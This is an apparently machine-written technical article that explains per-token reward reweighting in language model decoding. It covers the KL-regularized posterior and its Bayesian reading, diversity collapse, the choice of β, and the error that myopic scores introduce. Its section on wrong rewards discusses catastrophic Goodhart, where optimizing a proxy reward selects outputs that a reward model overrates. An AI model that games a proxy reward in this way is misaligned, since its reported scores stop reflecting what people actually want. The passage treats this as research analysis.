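# Per-token reward reweighting and the posterior it approximates

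## What is per-token reward reweighting?

Per-token reward reweighting is a method for steering a language model as it writes, without changing the model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The method multiplies each probability by a score for the text with that token added, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and draws the next token from the resulting distribution. A score for politeness makes polite continuations more likely. Giving a score of zero to any token that would break a programming language's syntax prevents the method from choosing it.

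Users normally care about the finished text, such as whether a reply helps or a program runs. Per-token reward reweighting acts on one token at a time, before the text is finished. Whether steering each token amounts to steering the whole text is a question about probability distributions, and stating it requires a little notation.

### How a language model assigns a probability to a text

The base model, written π_ref, is the language model before any steering. It works with a fixed vocabulary, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at somewhere around 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its input is a prefix: the prompt plus whatever tokens the model has produced so far. From the prefix it computes one number per vocabulary entry and converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole text y, with tokens y₁ to y_T,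 is then a product, in which the bar reads "given":

π_ref(y) = π_ref(y₁) × π_ref(y₂ | y₁) × … × π_ref(y_T | all earlier tokens)

The last token is a special end marker, so stopping has a probability too. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calculate the probability of the two-word text "The best". In their toy model, "The" comes first with probability 0.04, "best" follows it with probability 0.13, and the text then ends with probability 0.22. The whole text therefore has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144.

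A program generates text by sampling tokens from left to right. Aboulalaâ compares each draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a segment for each token whose length is that token's probability. The program appends the token the dart hits, runs the model on the longer prefix, and samples again. Because the probabilities of successive draws multiply, the program generates each text with exactly the probability given by the product above, without looking ahead at any step. This exactness holds for the base model, but it is not guaranteed once scores are introduced.

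### Rewards, constraints and potentials

A reward r is a number assigned to a finished text. For example, a restaurant review might get 2 if it is warm and 0 if it is hostile. This number often comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human judgments of which of two outputs is better. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, uses "reward model" more broadly for anything that evaluates an output for properties such as helpfulness, safety or correctness, including fixed rules and software tools such as compilers.

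A constraint is a condition that a finished text either meets or fails, such as being parseable as JSON, a standard format for structured data. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) give function calls and SQL database queries as further cases where applications need strict conformity and models do not reliably achieve it by themselves.

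Both fit under one heading. A potential φ is a non-negative factor that multiplies the probability of a finished text. For a constraint, φ is 1 if the text satisfies it and 0 if not. For a reward, φ = exp(r/β), where the temperature β sets how strongly the reward counts. At β = 1, the warm review's factor is e² ≈ 7.4 times that of the hostile one; at β = 2 it is only e ≈ 2.7 times as large. Multiplying the base probability of every finished text by its potential, and rescaling, gives the distribution that people usually want, which has the form of a Bayesian posterior:

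target probability of y = π_ref(y) × φ(y) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × φ(y) over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to one.

### Why steer during decoding?

The main alternative is to train the preference into the model's weights, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The trained model needs no extra machinery to generate text, but it is tied to one reward. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), whose *ARGS* was an early reward-guided decoder, point out that a developer who changes the reward model has to repeat the training. With steering, the developer swaps the scoring function and leaves the language model unchanged. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds that fine-tuning costs more than many users can afford, while a reward model can be much smaller than the model it steers and can be used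 with any base model.

Some rewards are poorly suited to training. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists rewards that are specific to one user, depend on context, change over time, or come from an evaluator whose internals are inaccessible. Constraints often vary in similar ways, since two requests to the same model may require different output formats. Token masks that enforce such formats are already routine, and Dang and colleagues name the OpenAI API among the commercial services that use them.

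Per-token reward reweighting requires extra computation for every token. ARGS runs its reward model on each of k candidate tokens at every step, which multiplies the computation needed for decoding by roughly k. Khanov and colleagues found little difference between k = 10 and k = 40, so k = 10 was enough in their setting.

### The rule for a single step

Write s for the score of an extended prefix. The steered probability q of a candidate token v is

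q(v | prefix) = π_ref(v | prefix) × s(prefix + v) / (sum of the same product over all candidate tokens)

When a reward model supplies the score, s is usually exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's output on the unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues write the same rule by adding β times the reward to the logarithm of the base probability, so their β corresponds to 1/β here. ARGS calls this multiplier w. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the raw reward with a learned estimate of future reward, and in practice scores only the tokens that the base model ranks highest.

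Suppose the prefix is "The service was" and only three tokens can follow. The extended prefixes have sentiment scores of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| Next token | Base probability | Reward of extended prefix | Factor exp(r/β) | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| fine | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| excellent | 0.20 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

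The products sum to 2.79, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. "Excellent" has gone from the least likely token to the most likely, but "slow" still has a probability of nearly one in five. Raising β to 2 weakens the reweighting and leaves the three tokens almost equally likely, at 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. The same rule can enforce a constraint if the scores are 0 or 1. Forbidding "slow" gives it a score of 0 and the other two tokens a score of 1, so the products are 0, 0.30 and 0.20, and the steered probabilities are 0, 0.60 and 0.40. This use of 0/1 scores is called locally constrained decoding.

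Two measures describe how far such a step moves the distribution. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In the sentiment example it is 0.33, the rise in the probability of "excellent". In the forbidden-word example it is 0.50, the probability that "slow" had before it was forbidden.

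The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p averages the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, with q supplying the weights:

KL(q‖p) = sum over outcomes of q × ln(q/p)

The sentiment step's divergence from the base model is 0.32 nats, the unit when using natural logarithms. Divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. In the forbidden-word example, it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the masked distribution to the base model, but infinite in the other direction, because the base model gives probability 0.50 to a word that the mask makes impossible.

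KL divergence is convenient for text because it adds up along the sequence. Entesari and colleagues write the divergence between two distributions over whole texts as the sum of the expected divergences at each position, with the expectation taken over prefixes that the steered model produces. If every step of a 100-token text moved the distribution as far as the sentiment step did, the total would be 32 nats. Total variation distance cannot add up this way because it never exceeds 1, but it is easier to interpret, as an error in probability.

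### Drawing a token or taking the top one

Once the rule has produced the steered probabilities, a program can either sample the next token from them or take the most probable token. Khanov and colleagues offer both methods, which they call ARGS-stochastic and ARGS-greedy. In the sentiment example, ARGS-greedy would always write "excellent", while ARGS-stochastic would write it 53% of the time.

The difference between sampling and greedy selection grows over a longer text. If the leading token had probability 0.53 at each of ten steps, a sampler would choose it at every step about once in 570 attempts, while a greedy program would do so every time. Greedy selection also doesn't reliably find the most probable text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that it can miss a highly probable word that becomes available only after a less probable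 one.

Greedy selection returns one text per prompt (ties aside), so it cannot reproduce a distribution that spreads its probability over many texts. Only the sampling version can therefore be compared with the target distribution. The best-known result for ARGS, an average reward 19.56% higher than that of ordinary greedy decoding, comes from ARGS-greedy and was measured with the same reward model used to guide the decoding. This is evidence that the search raises the reward, but not evidence about how well the method samples from a target distribution.

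Papers use "greedy" and "myopic" in different senses. Dang and colleagues call locally constrained decoding "greedy and myopic", although it samples its tokens at random; they mean that the mask checks the rule one step at a time. Aboulalaâ calls taking the top token myopic. It is safer to reserve "greedy" for taking the top token and "myopic" for a score that ignores how the chosen token changes the prospects of the finished text. The two properties are independent, since a program can sample with a myopic score or take the top token under a score that accounts for those prospects.

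### Normalizing over one token or over all texts

The per-token rule and the target distribution both multiply a base probability by a factor and divide by a sum, but the sums are very different. The per-token rule normalizes locally, summing over the vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, or over a handful if the program scores only the leading candidates. The target normalizes globally, summing over every possible text. With 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 sequences of length 100, and without a limit on length the number is infinite. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, no general-purpose algorithm computes such a sum.

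The global constant Z and the local sum also differ in how they affect texts' relative probabilities, as well as in compute. Z is the same for every text, so dividing by it preserves the ratio between any two texts' probabilities. The local sum depends on the prefix, so two texts that pass through different prefixes are divided by different numbers, and their ratio can change.

*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) isolates this effect with top-k truncation, which keeps the k most probable tokens at each step and discards the rest. This amounts to scoring each kept token 1 and each discarded token 0. The surviving probabilities can then be rescaled at each step (local normalization) or once over all surviving texts (global normalization). In the paper's smallest example, with four symbols, two-symbol texts and k = 2, the model gives "ab" a higher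 probability than "ba". Local normalization reverses that order, while global normalization preserves it.

They also prove that for some models the KL divergence between the two versions grows at least in proportion to the maximum length of the text. If truncation keeps at least 90% of the probability at each step, the divergence cannot exceed about 0.105 nats per token of maximum length. The lower bound is for badly behaved models constructed for the proof, so it does not establish whether the divergence grows this way for ordinary models.

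A token-by-token sampler can match a globally normalized target exactly if it draws each token from the target's own next-token probabilities. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* includes a proof that every distribution over finite texts factors exactly into such probabilities. The probability of a prefix is the total probability of all texts that begin with it. The correct probability of the next token is then the probability of the prefix with that token added, divided by the probability of the prefix without it. These next-token probabilities are hard to compute because each depends on a sum over all the ways the text could continue.

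Per-token reweighting replaces those unavailable probabilities with ones that a program can compute during decoding. Rashid and colleagues say it is unclear whether the resulting distribution equals the target, or even approximates it, for the reward-guided decoders they examined. The answer depends on the score, so we need to know which scores make the two distributions agree and how much the distributions differ under other scores.

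## Why is the KL-regularized optimum a posterior, and should an aligned model sample from it?

The target distribution solves an optimization problem that developers already pose when they train with RLHF. Reward alone would push a model toward whatever text scores highest, so the usual training objective also charges for distance from the base model. For a distribution π over finished texts, the objective is

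J(π) = E_π[r] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π[r] is the average reward of texts drawn from π. A larger β makes departures from the base model more expensive. Exactly one distribution maximizes J: the base model multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalized. The derivation is short, and it also gives the exact cost of using any other distribution.

### From the objective to the optimum

Start by writing both terms as a single sum over texts:

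J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

By the definition of the target, the denominator is Z × π*(y). Substituting this and taking Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique maximizer and J(π*) = β ln Z. Subtracting one value from the other gives the regret, meaning the objective value that π gives up:

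J(π*) − J(π) = β × KL(π‖π*)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result for rewards with an upper bound, which keeps Z finite. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity for any π, whether a fine-tuned network or the output of a decoder, that gives no probability to texts the base model rules out. The identity implies that the objective value π loses relative to the optimum equals its sampling error, up to the factor β.

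As a check, we can treat "slow", "fine" and "excellent" as complete one-word reviews, with the earlier base probabilities and rewards and β = 1. The per-token rule and the global target then coincide because there is only one word to choose.

| Distribution | Mean reward | KL from base model | Objective J | KL to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Posterior | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0 |
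| Always "excellent" | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Always writing "excellent" earns the most reward, but it gives a lower objective J than the unchanged base model because its KL divergence from that model is 1.61 nats. The last column shows how far each row's J falls below the best possible value.

The divergence in the identity averages over the texts that π produces, so it can stay small even when π never produces many of the texts that the posterior would. Suppose a sampler matched the posterior's relative probabilities on texts that hold half of its probability mass, and never produced the rest. Its regret would be only β ln 2, or 0.07 units of reward at β = 0.1, although its total variation distance from the posterior would be 0.5. A small regret is therefore weak evidence that a sampler covers the whole posterior.

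### Prior, likelihood and evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence, then divides by the total probability of that evidence. Here the prior is π_ref, the likelihood is exp(r/β) and the total is Z. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a probability. If r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive. Any reward with a maximum can be made to satisfy the assumption, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes Z but not π*.

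The posterior π* is also exactly the distribution of texts kept by rejection sampling. A program draws a text from the base model, keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise discards it and draws again. In the review example, it would keep every "excellent" draft, 37% of the "fine" drafts and 14% of the "slow" ones, or about 38% of drafts overall. For long texts with rare high rewards, the acceptance rate can be too small to be practical, which is why people look for other samplers.

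As β grows, every factor exp(r/β) approaches 1 and the posterior approaches the base model. At β = 10 the three reviews have probabilities 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to their base model probabilities. As β shrinks toward zero, the posterior concentrates on the texts with the highest reward, and at β = 0.1 "excellent" has a probability over 0.999. If several texts tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in the same proportions as under the base model.

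For a hard constraint, the posterior is the base model conditioned on the text being valid. Each valid text has posterior probability π_ref(y)/Z, where Z is the probability that the base model produces a valid text. In Korbak and colleagues' example, a dialogue system must never curse. Texts with curse words get probability zero, while all other texts keep their relative probabilities. Dymetman proves that, among all distributions that never break the rule, the posterior is closest to the base model, at a KL divergence of −ln Z. If the base model satisfies the rule 1% of the time, this divergence is 4.6 nats.

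As in the forbidden-word example, KL(π‖π*) is infinite if π gives any probability to an invalid text, so the regret identity can't rank two samplers that both occasionally produce invalid texts. Total variation distance can rank them, and so can the reverse divergence, KL(π*‖π), if π can produce every valid text.

### Choosing a target and sampling from it

Korbak and colleagues point out that, without the KL term, the distribution that maximizes average reward puts all its probability on the single best text, or spreads it arbitrarily over the texts that tie for best. They call this distribution collapse, and they link it to losses of fluency and diversity that earlier researchers had observed in translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. Even if one text really were the best, nobody would want a language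 model that wrote only that text.

Adding the KL term turns the problem into variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution within a manageable family. Here the family is the set of distributions that a network can represent, and training searches it by adjusting the weights. At β = 1, J(π) is a lower bound on ln Z, and the gap is exactly KL(π‖π*).

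The more useful consequence is that we can choose which distribution the model should sample from separately from how to sample from it. RL training and decoding-time steering are then two algorithms for the same target. Either can fail because the target doesn't match what people want or because the algorithm doesn't reach the target. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this separation in *Agentic Monte Carlo* to steer agents built on proprietary models whose weights they cannot train. They keep the proprietary model as a fixed prior and sample from the posterior with the help of a small learned value function.

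Korbak and colleagues also questioned whether RL is the right framework. They argued that RL degenerates without divergence minimization, whereas a method that minimizes KL(π*‖π), and so is not equivalent to RL, obtains comparable results. They credited divergence minimization for RLHF's success. Their argument is a reasonable case for thinking in terms of a target distribution, but it does not establish that this particular target is a good one. They also acknowledged that their account doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

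### Does the posterior preserve diversity?

Models trained with a KL penalty still lose diversity, and researchers disagree about whether the target distribution or the training causes the loss. A decoder that samples the target more accurately would restore diversity if training missed a diverse target, but even a perfect sampler would produce narrow outputs if the target itself is narrow.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the approximation. They work with verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, and their target π* is the base model conditioned on a correct answer. Training that minimizes the "reverse" divergence, KL(π‖π*), penalizes putting probability on bad answers much more than putting too little on good ones. The "forward" divergence, KL(π*‖π), penalizes putting too little on good answers. They trained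 models with a range of divergences between the two to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by computer. Models trained near the forward end solved the most theorems when allowed 256 attempts, while those near the reverse end did best on a single attempt.

Dymetman built a small example in which the collapse can be measured exactly. Texts are three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three, and the last token must match the first. The trained model conditions only on the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. With β = 0.1, training puts 97% of the probability on one of the nine valid texts. At very small β, the trained model's total variation distance from the conditioned base model is about 0.67, although a model with the same limitation could reach about 0.37. Training can collapse even when the model is able to represent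 the target, because the early push toward valid answers leads to a narrow solution.

On the other side, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the target. Their argument uses the ratio of two texts' posterior probabilities, from which Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

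The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the base model's odds between two texts by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of weak regularization, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If two texts have equal rewards, the rarer one stays rarer by the same ratio as in the base model, whatever the value of β.

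Both explanations hold, for different rewards. With graded rewards and a small β, the posterior is narrow, so even exact sampling would be narrow. With right-or-wrong rewards, the posterior's chance of a correct answer on any prompt is at least as high as the base model's, and therefore so is its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that multi-attempt performance often degrades in models trained with such rewards, even as single-attempt accuracy improves. If multi-attempt performance falls below the base model's, the posterior can't be the cause, so the cause must be the training or a missing KL term.

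### When the reward is wrong

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, so conditioning on a high score selects both good texts and texts the reward model overrates. This is the most serious objection to treating π* as the goal, because a more accurate sampler would still produce the overrated texts.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The outcome of optimizing the proxy depends on how quickly the probability of extreme errors falls off. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

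If the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, for instance, a policy could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This would raise the average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 would increase the average reward by at least as much, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the texts would be unchanged, so true utility would barely change while the proxy score rose sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

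When the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, the posterior does not exist, because its normalizer Z, the base model's average of exp(r/β), is infinite at every β. Real systems have finite vocabularies and length limits, so Z stays finite, but a few texts with greatly overestimated rewards can still dominate it. A similar problem can arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also study conditioning on a proxy score above a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns average utility to the base model's level. If the errors are independent but light-tailed and utility is unbounded, average utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

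Their measurements are mildly reassuring. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the larger of the two. The reward distributions mostly looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model overrates. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03 units, a very small gain for that much divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

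Besides light tails, the favorable theorems assume that the error is independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues think this independence fails in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. Conditioning on a high score then selects mostly mediocre outputs whose scores the noise has raised. They suggest that a similar dependence between error and utility explains earlier experiments in which true quality fell once a model had moved too far from its base.

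Bounding the reward and keeping β large are both partial remedies. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but clipping can misstate the goal. For example, clipped rewards would penalize a trading program equally for a large loss and a ruinous one. A large β limits how much more common any kind of text can become. Its probability under the posterior is at most exp((r_max − r̄)/β) times its probability under the base model, where r_max is the highest possible reward and r̄ is the base model's average reward. If r_max is 2 above the average and β = 1, a failure that the reward model fails to detect can become at most 7.4 times as frequent. At β = 0.1 the limit is a factor of nearly 500 million, which is too large to offer useful protection.

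Korbak and colleagues separate choosing the target distribution from sampling from it, and all this does belong to choosing the target. But when the proxy is poor, an inaccurate sampler may stay closer to the base model than π* does, and so may do less harm.

### Single answers and inherited faults

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to want a full distribution even for translation and summarization, which seem to call for one best answer. A developer can use the distribution to measure the model's uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often poor. Methods that draw several outputs and compare them, such as taking the most common answer to a question, frequently do better. But a user who needs one translation still needs a rule for choosing it. Hwang and colleagues, who approximate the posterior over an agent's trajectories, suggest keeping the trajectory with the highest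 reward. Theorem proving is different because one success among many attempts is enough, and a hard theorem may require an unusual proof.

Another difficulty is that the posterior keeps any fault in the prior that the reward doesn't penalize. If the base model makes the doctor a man in 95% of its stories and the reward is the same either way, the doctor will still be a man in 95% of the posterior's stories. Correcting an imbalance requires a reward difference large enough to offset the prior. A text that is 10,000 times rarer than another under the base model must score 9.2β higher to become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but rare answers until all good answers are about equally likely. The result is still a posterior of the same form, with a different reward.

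Most replies to these objections keep the posterior's form and change r, β or π_ref. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it also means that sampling from the posterior is no evidence of alignment until someone has defended all three choices. The case for π* is strongest when the reward is an accurate check, such as a parser or proof checker, and the base model already produces good valid texts. It is much weaker when a learned reward model stands in for human judgment and β is small.

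### Setting β, and what training recipes do

Korbak and colleagues conceded that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β. The number has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman proposes specifying the share of valid outputs instead and solving for β. If the base model is valid with probability A and the desired share is μ, then

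1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A)

To reach 90% validity, β must be 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, β is infinite and no steering is needed. A developer can estimate the base model's success rate, A, from a batch of samples. For graded rewards, β still determines the average reward, but no simple formula relates the two.

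Recent recipes for training with verifiable rewards differ on whether to keep the KL term. Most build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The report on *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a KL penalty whose strength varies by domain and adds that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of 0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the term because two GPUs did not have enough memory to hold both the reference model and the model being trained.

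Experiments with the KL penalty give mixed results. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training but gave clearly lower accuracy than its own method, which varies the prompts. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) finds that even a coefficient of 0.005 slows the collapse when the reward is the model's own certainty, a much less trustworthy signal than a checked answer. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a theoretical analysis that is one way to reconcile such results. It finds that the penalty preserves diversity when the base model is capable, at some cost in training accuracy, and holds back learning when the base model is weak.

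Including a KL term does not guarantee that training moves the model toward the posterior. Computing the exact divergence over whole texts is impractical, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four common ways of doing this and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. The version that GRPO made popular gives the wrong gradient, so it does not optimize the stated objective. In another version, the penalty's average gradient is exactly zero, so on average the penalty has no effect. In the paper's tests on mathematics and science questions, models trained with the correct gradient performed better on both the kind of task they had trained on and other kinds. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the KL term measures distance from a recent snapshot of the model in training instead of from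 a fixed base model, so the optimum is a posterior with that snapshot as its prior.

Setting β to 0 also differs from making it very small. As β approaches zero with right-or-wrong rewards, the posterior converges to the base model conditioned on a correct answer. At exactly zero, every distribution over correct answers is equally good, including one that always gives the same answer. A model trained with β = 0 is a poor benchmark for how well a decoder approximates π*, because it was not trained to match π*.

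## What error does ignoring the future introduce?

Per-token reweighting samples exactly from the posterior if it scores each token by the look-ahead value V*, the average potential of the texts the base model would go on to write. Other scores generally produce a distribution that differs from the posterior, and a short calculation gives the error for every text.

### The exact next-token rule

For a constraint, V*(prefix) is the probability that the base model completes the prefix into a valid text. For a reward, it is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions. A finished text has nothing left to complete, so its value is φ. Every text completes the empty prefix, so the empty prefix's value is Z.

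Summing the posterior probabilities of all the texts that begin with a given prefix gives

π*(prefix) = π_ref(prefix) × V*(prefix) / Z

Dividing the probability of the prefix with a token v added by that of the prefix alone cancels Z and leaves the next-token rule:

π*(v | prefix) = π_ref(v | prefix) × V*(prefix + v) / V*(prefix)

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves the rule this way and notes that Yang and Klein had observed it in 2021. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result for optimal twist functions.

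Since the next-token probabilities sum to one, summing the rule over v gives a recursion:

V*(prefix) = Σ π_ref(v | prefix) × V*(prefix + v)

The value of a prefix is the base model's average of the values one token later. This recursion determines V* for every prefix, working backward from φ on the finished texts. It also explains why normalizing at every step introduces no error when the score is V*. The local sum at each step equals V*(prefix), the score the previous token received, so the two cancel as the text grows, leaving only φ(y)/Z at the end.

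For rewards, the look-ahead value V* depends on the spread of rewards as well as their average. Suppose half the completions of one prefix earn 2 and half earn 0, while every completion of a second prefix earns 1. The average rewards are equal, but at β = 1, V* is 4.19 for the first prefix and 2.72 for the second, so the posterior favors the first, riskier prefix. The soft values, β ln V*, are 1.43 and 1.00. The soft value approaches the highest reward the base model could still reach from the prefix as β shrinks, and the average reward as β grows.

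Multiplying the scores of all candidate tokens by the same number doesn't change their probabilities, because normalization cancels it. The rule therefore stays exact if the score is V* times any positive factor that depends only on the prefix, but no other score gives the right probabilities at that prefix. For a target built from per-token rewards, *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) separates out the part that a naive decoder omits and calls it the "future correction". The naive rule sets this correction to 1, which is generally right only at the last token.

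### A formula for the error

Let V̂ be any score that is positive wherever V* is and equals φ on finished texts. The value it gives the empty prefix can be any positive number. For step t of a text x, define

L_t = Σ π_ref(v | prefix) × V̂(prefix + v) / V̂(prefix)

where the prefix is the first t − 1 tokens of x. L_t is the base model's average of V̂ after the next token, divided by V̂ before it. The decoder's local sum at this step is L_t × V̂(prefix), so it writes the token x_t with probability

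π_ref(x_t | prefix) × V̂(prefix + x_t) / (L_t × V̂(prefix))

Now multiply these probabilities over all T tokens. The base probabilities combine into π_ref(x), and each V̂ in a numerator cancels against the next denominator. What remains is

q(x) = π_ref(x) × φ(x) / (V̂(empty) × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_T)

Dividing the posterior probability π_ref(x) × φ(x) / Z by q(x) gives the error identity:

π*(x) / q(x) = (V̂(empty) / Z) × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_T

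The factor in brackets is the same for every text, so π*(x)/q(x) is proportional to the product of the L_t. Compared with π*, the decoder produces a text too often when this product is small and too rarely when it is large. When V̂ = V*, the recursion makes every L_t equal to 1 and V̂(empty) equal to Z, so q equals π*. *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing models to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning, states the identity for its own decoder, with local normalizing constants in place of the L_t.

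Without the requirement that V̂ equal φ on finished texts, the identity needs a further factor of φ(x)/V̂(x), and a wrong V̂ can have L_t = 1 at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that such a V̂ is the exact look-ahead value for some other potential, so the decoder samples exactly from that potential's posterior instead of the intended one.

The identity also gives the KL divergence. Because the posterior probabilities sum to one, Z/V̂(empty) must equal the average of the product L₁ × … × L_T over the decoder's own texts. Taking logarithms gives

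KL(q‖π*) = ln(average of the product) − average of ln(the product)

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the two are equal only when the product is the same for every text. The error therefore depends on how much the product varies between texts. When it varies little, the divergence is roughly half the variance of the product's logarithm.

With a token mask, V̂ is 1 for every permitted prefix, so L_t is the share of the base model's probability that the mask keeps at step t. A mask that removes 99% of the probability at every step introduces no error, but one that removes almost nothing along some texts and almost everything along others distorts the output badly.

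### Two first tokens

Suppose the base model begins a text with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and the second token determines whether the text is valid. Of the base model's continuations, 10% are valid after A and 90% are valid after B. The posterior probability of A is therefore 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.10.

A mask allows both first tokens because a valid text can begin with either, so the probability of A stays at 0.50. If the decoder writes A, the mask removes nine-tenths of the probability at the second step and scales the remaining tenth up to one. Every text that begins with A ends up valid, but the decoder never lowers the probability of A to account for the removed continuations.

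| First token | Look-ahead value V* | L₁ × L₂ | Probability under masking | Posterior probability | π*/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 × 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.90 | 1 × 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |

Here V̂(empty) is 1 and Z is 0.5, so the last column is twice the product of the L_t. Masking and the posterior agree about everything after the first token, which makes the total variation distance between them 0.40. The KL divergence is

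KL(q‖π*) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51 nats

Counting only valid outputs would not reveal the error, because both distributions produce only valid texts. Scoring the first token by V* instead gives products of 0.05 and 0.45, which normalize to the correct probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90.

Suppose a text consists of ten independent copies of this choice. Their divergences add, so the total is 5.1 nats, and the total variation distance rises to 0.88. All ten choices are B in 35% of texts drawn from the posterior, but in only about 0.1% of texts produced by masking. Rejection sampling would still be exact, but it would accept only one draft in 1,024, compared with one in two for a single copy.

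### When a myopic score is exact or nearly so

A myopic score is exact when the choice of token does not affect how well the rest of the text is likely to score. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a base model that writes a, b and c independently and with equal probability, under a rule that forbids c. After any permitted prefix, the chance of finishing without a c is 2/3 raised to the number of remaining positions. This chance is the same whether the next token is a or b, so masking c samples exactly from the posterior. Masking can therefore be exact even when the base model would almost never satisfy the constraint by chance. At length 100, the base model in this example would do so only about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

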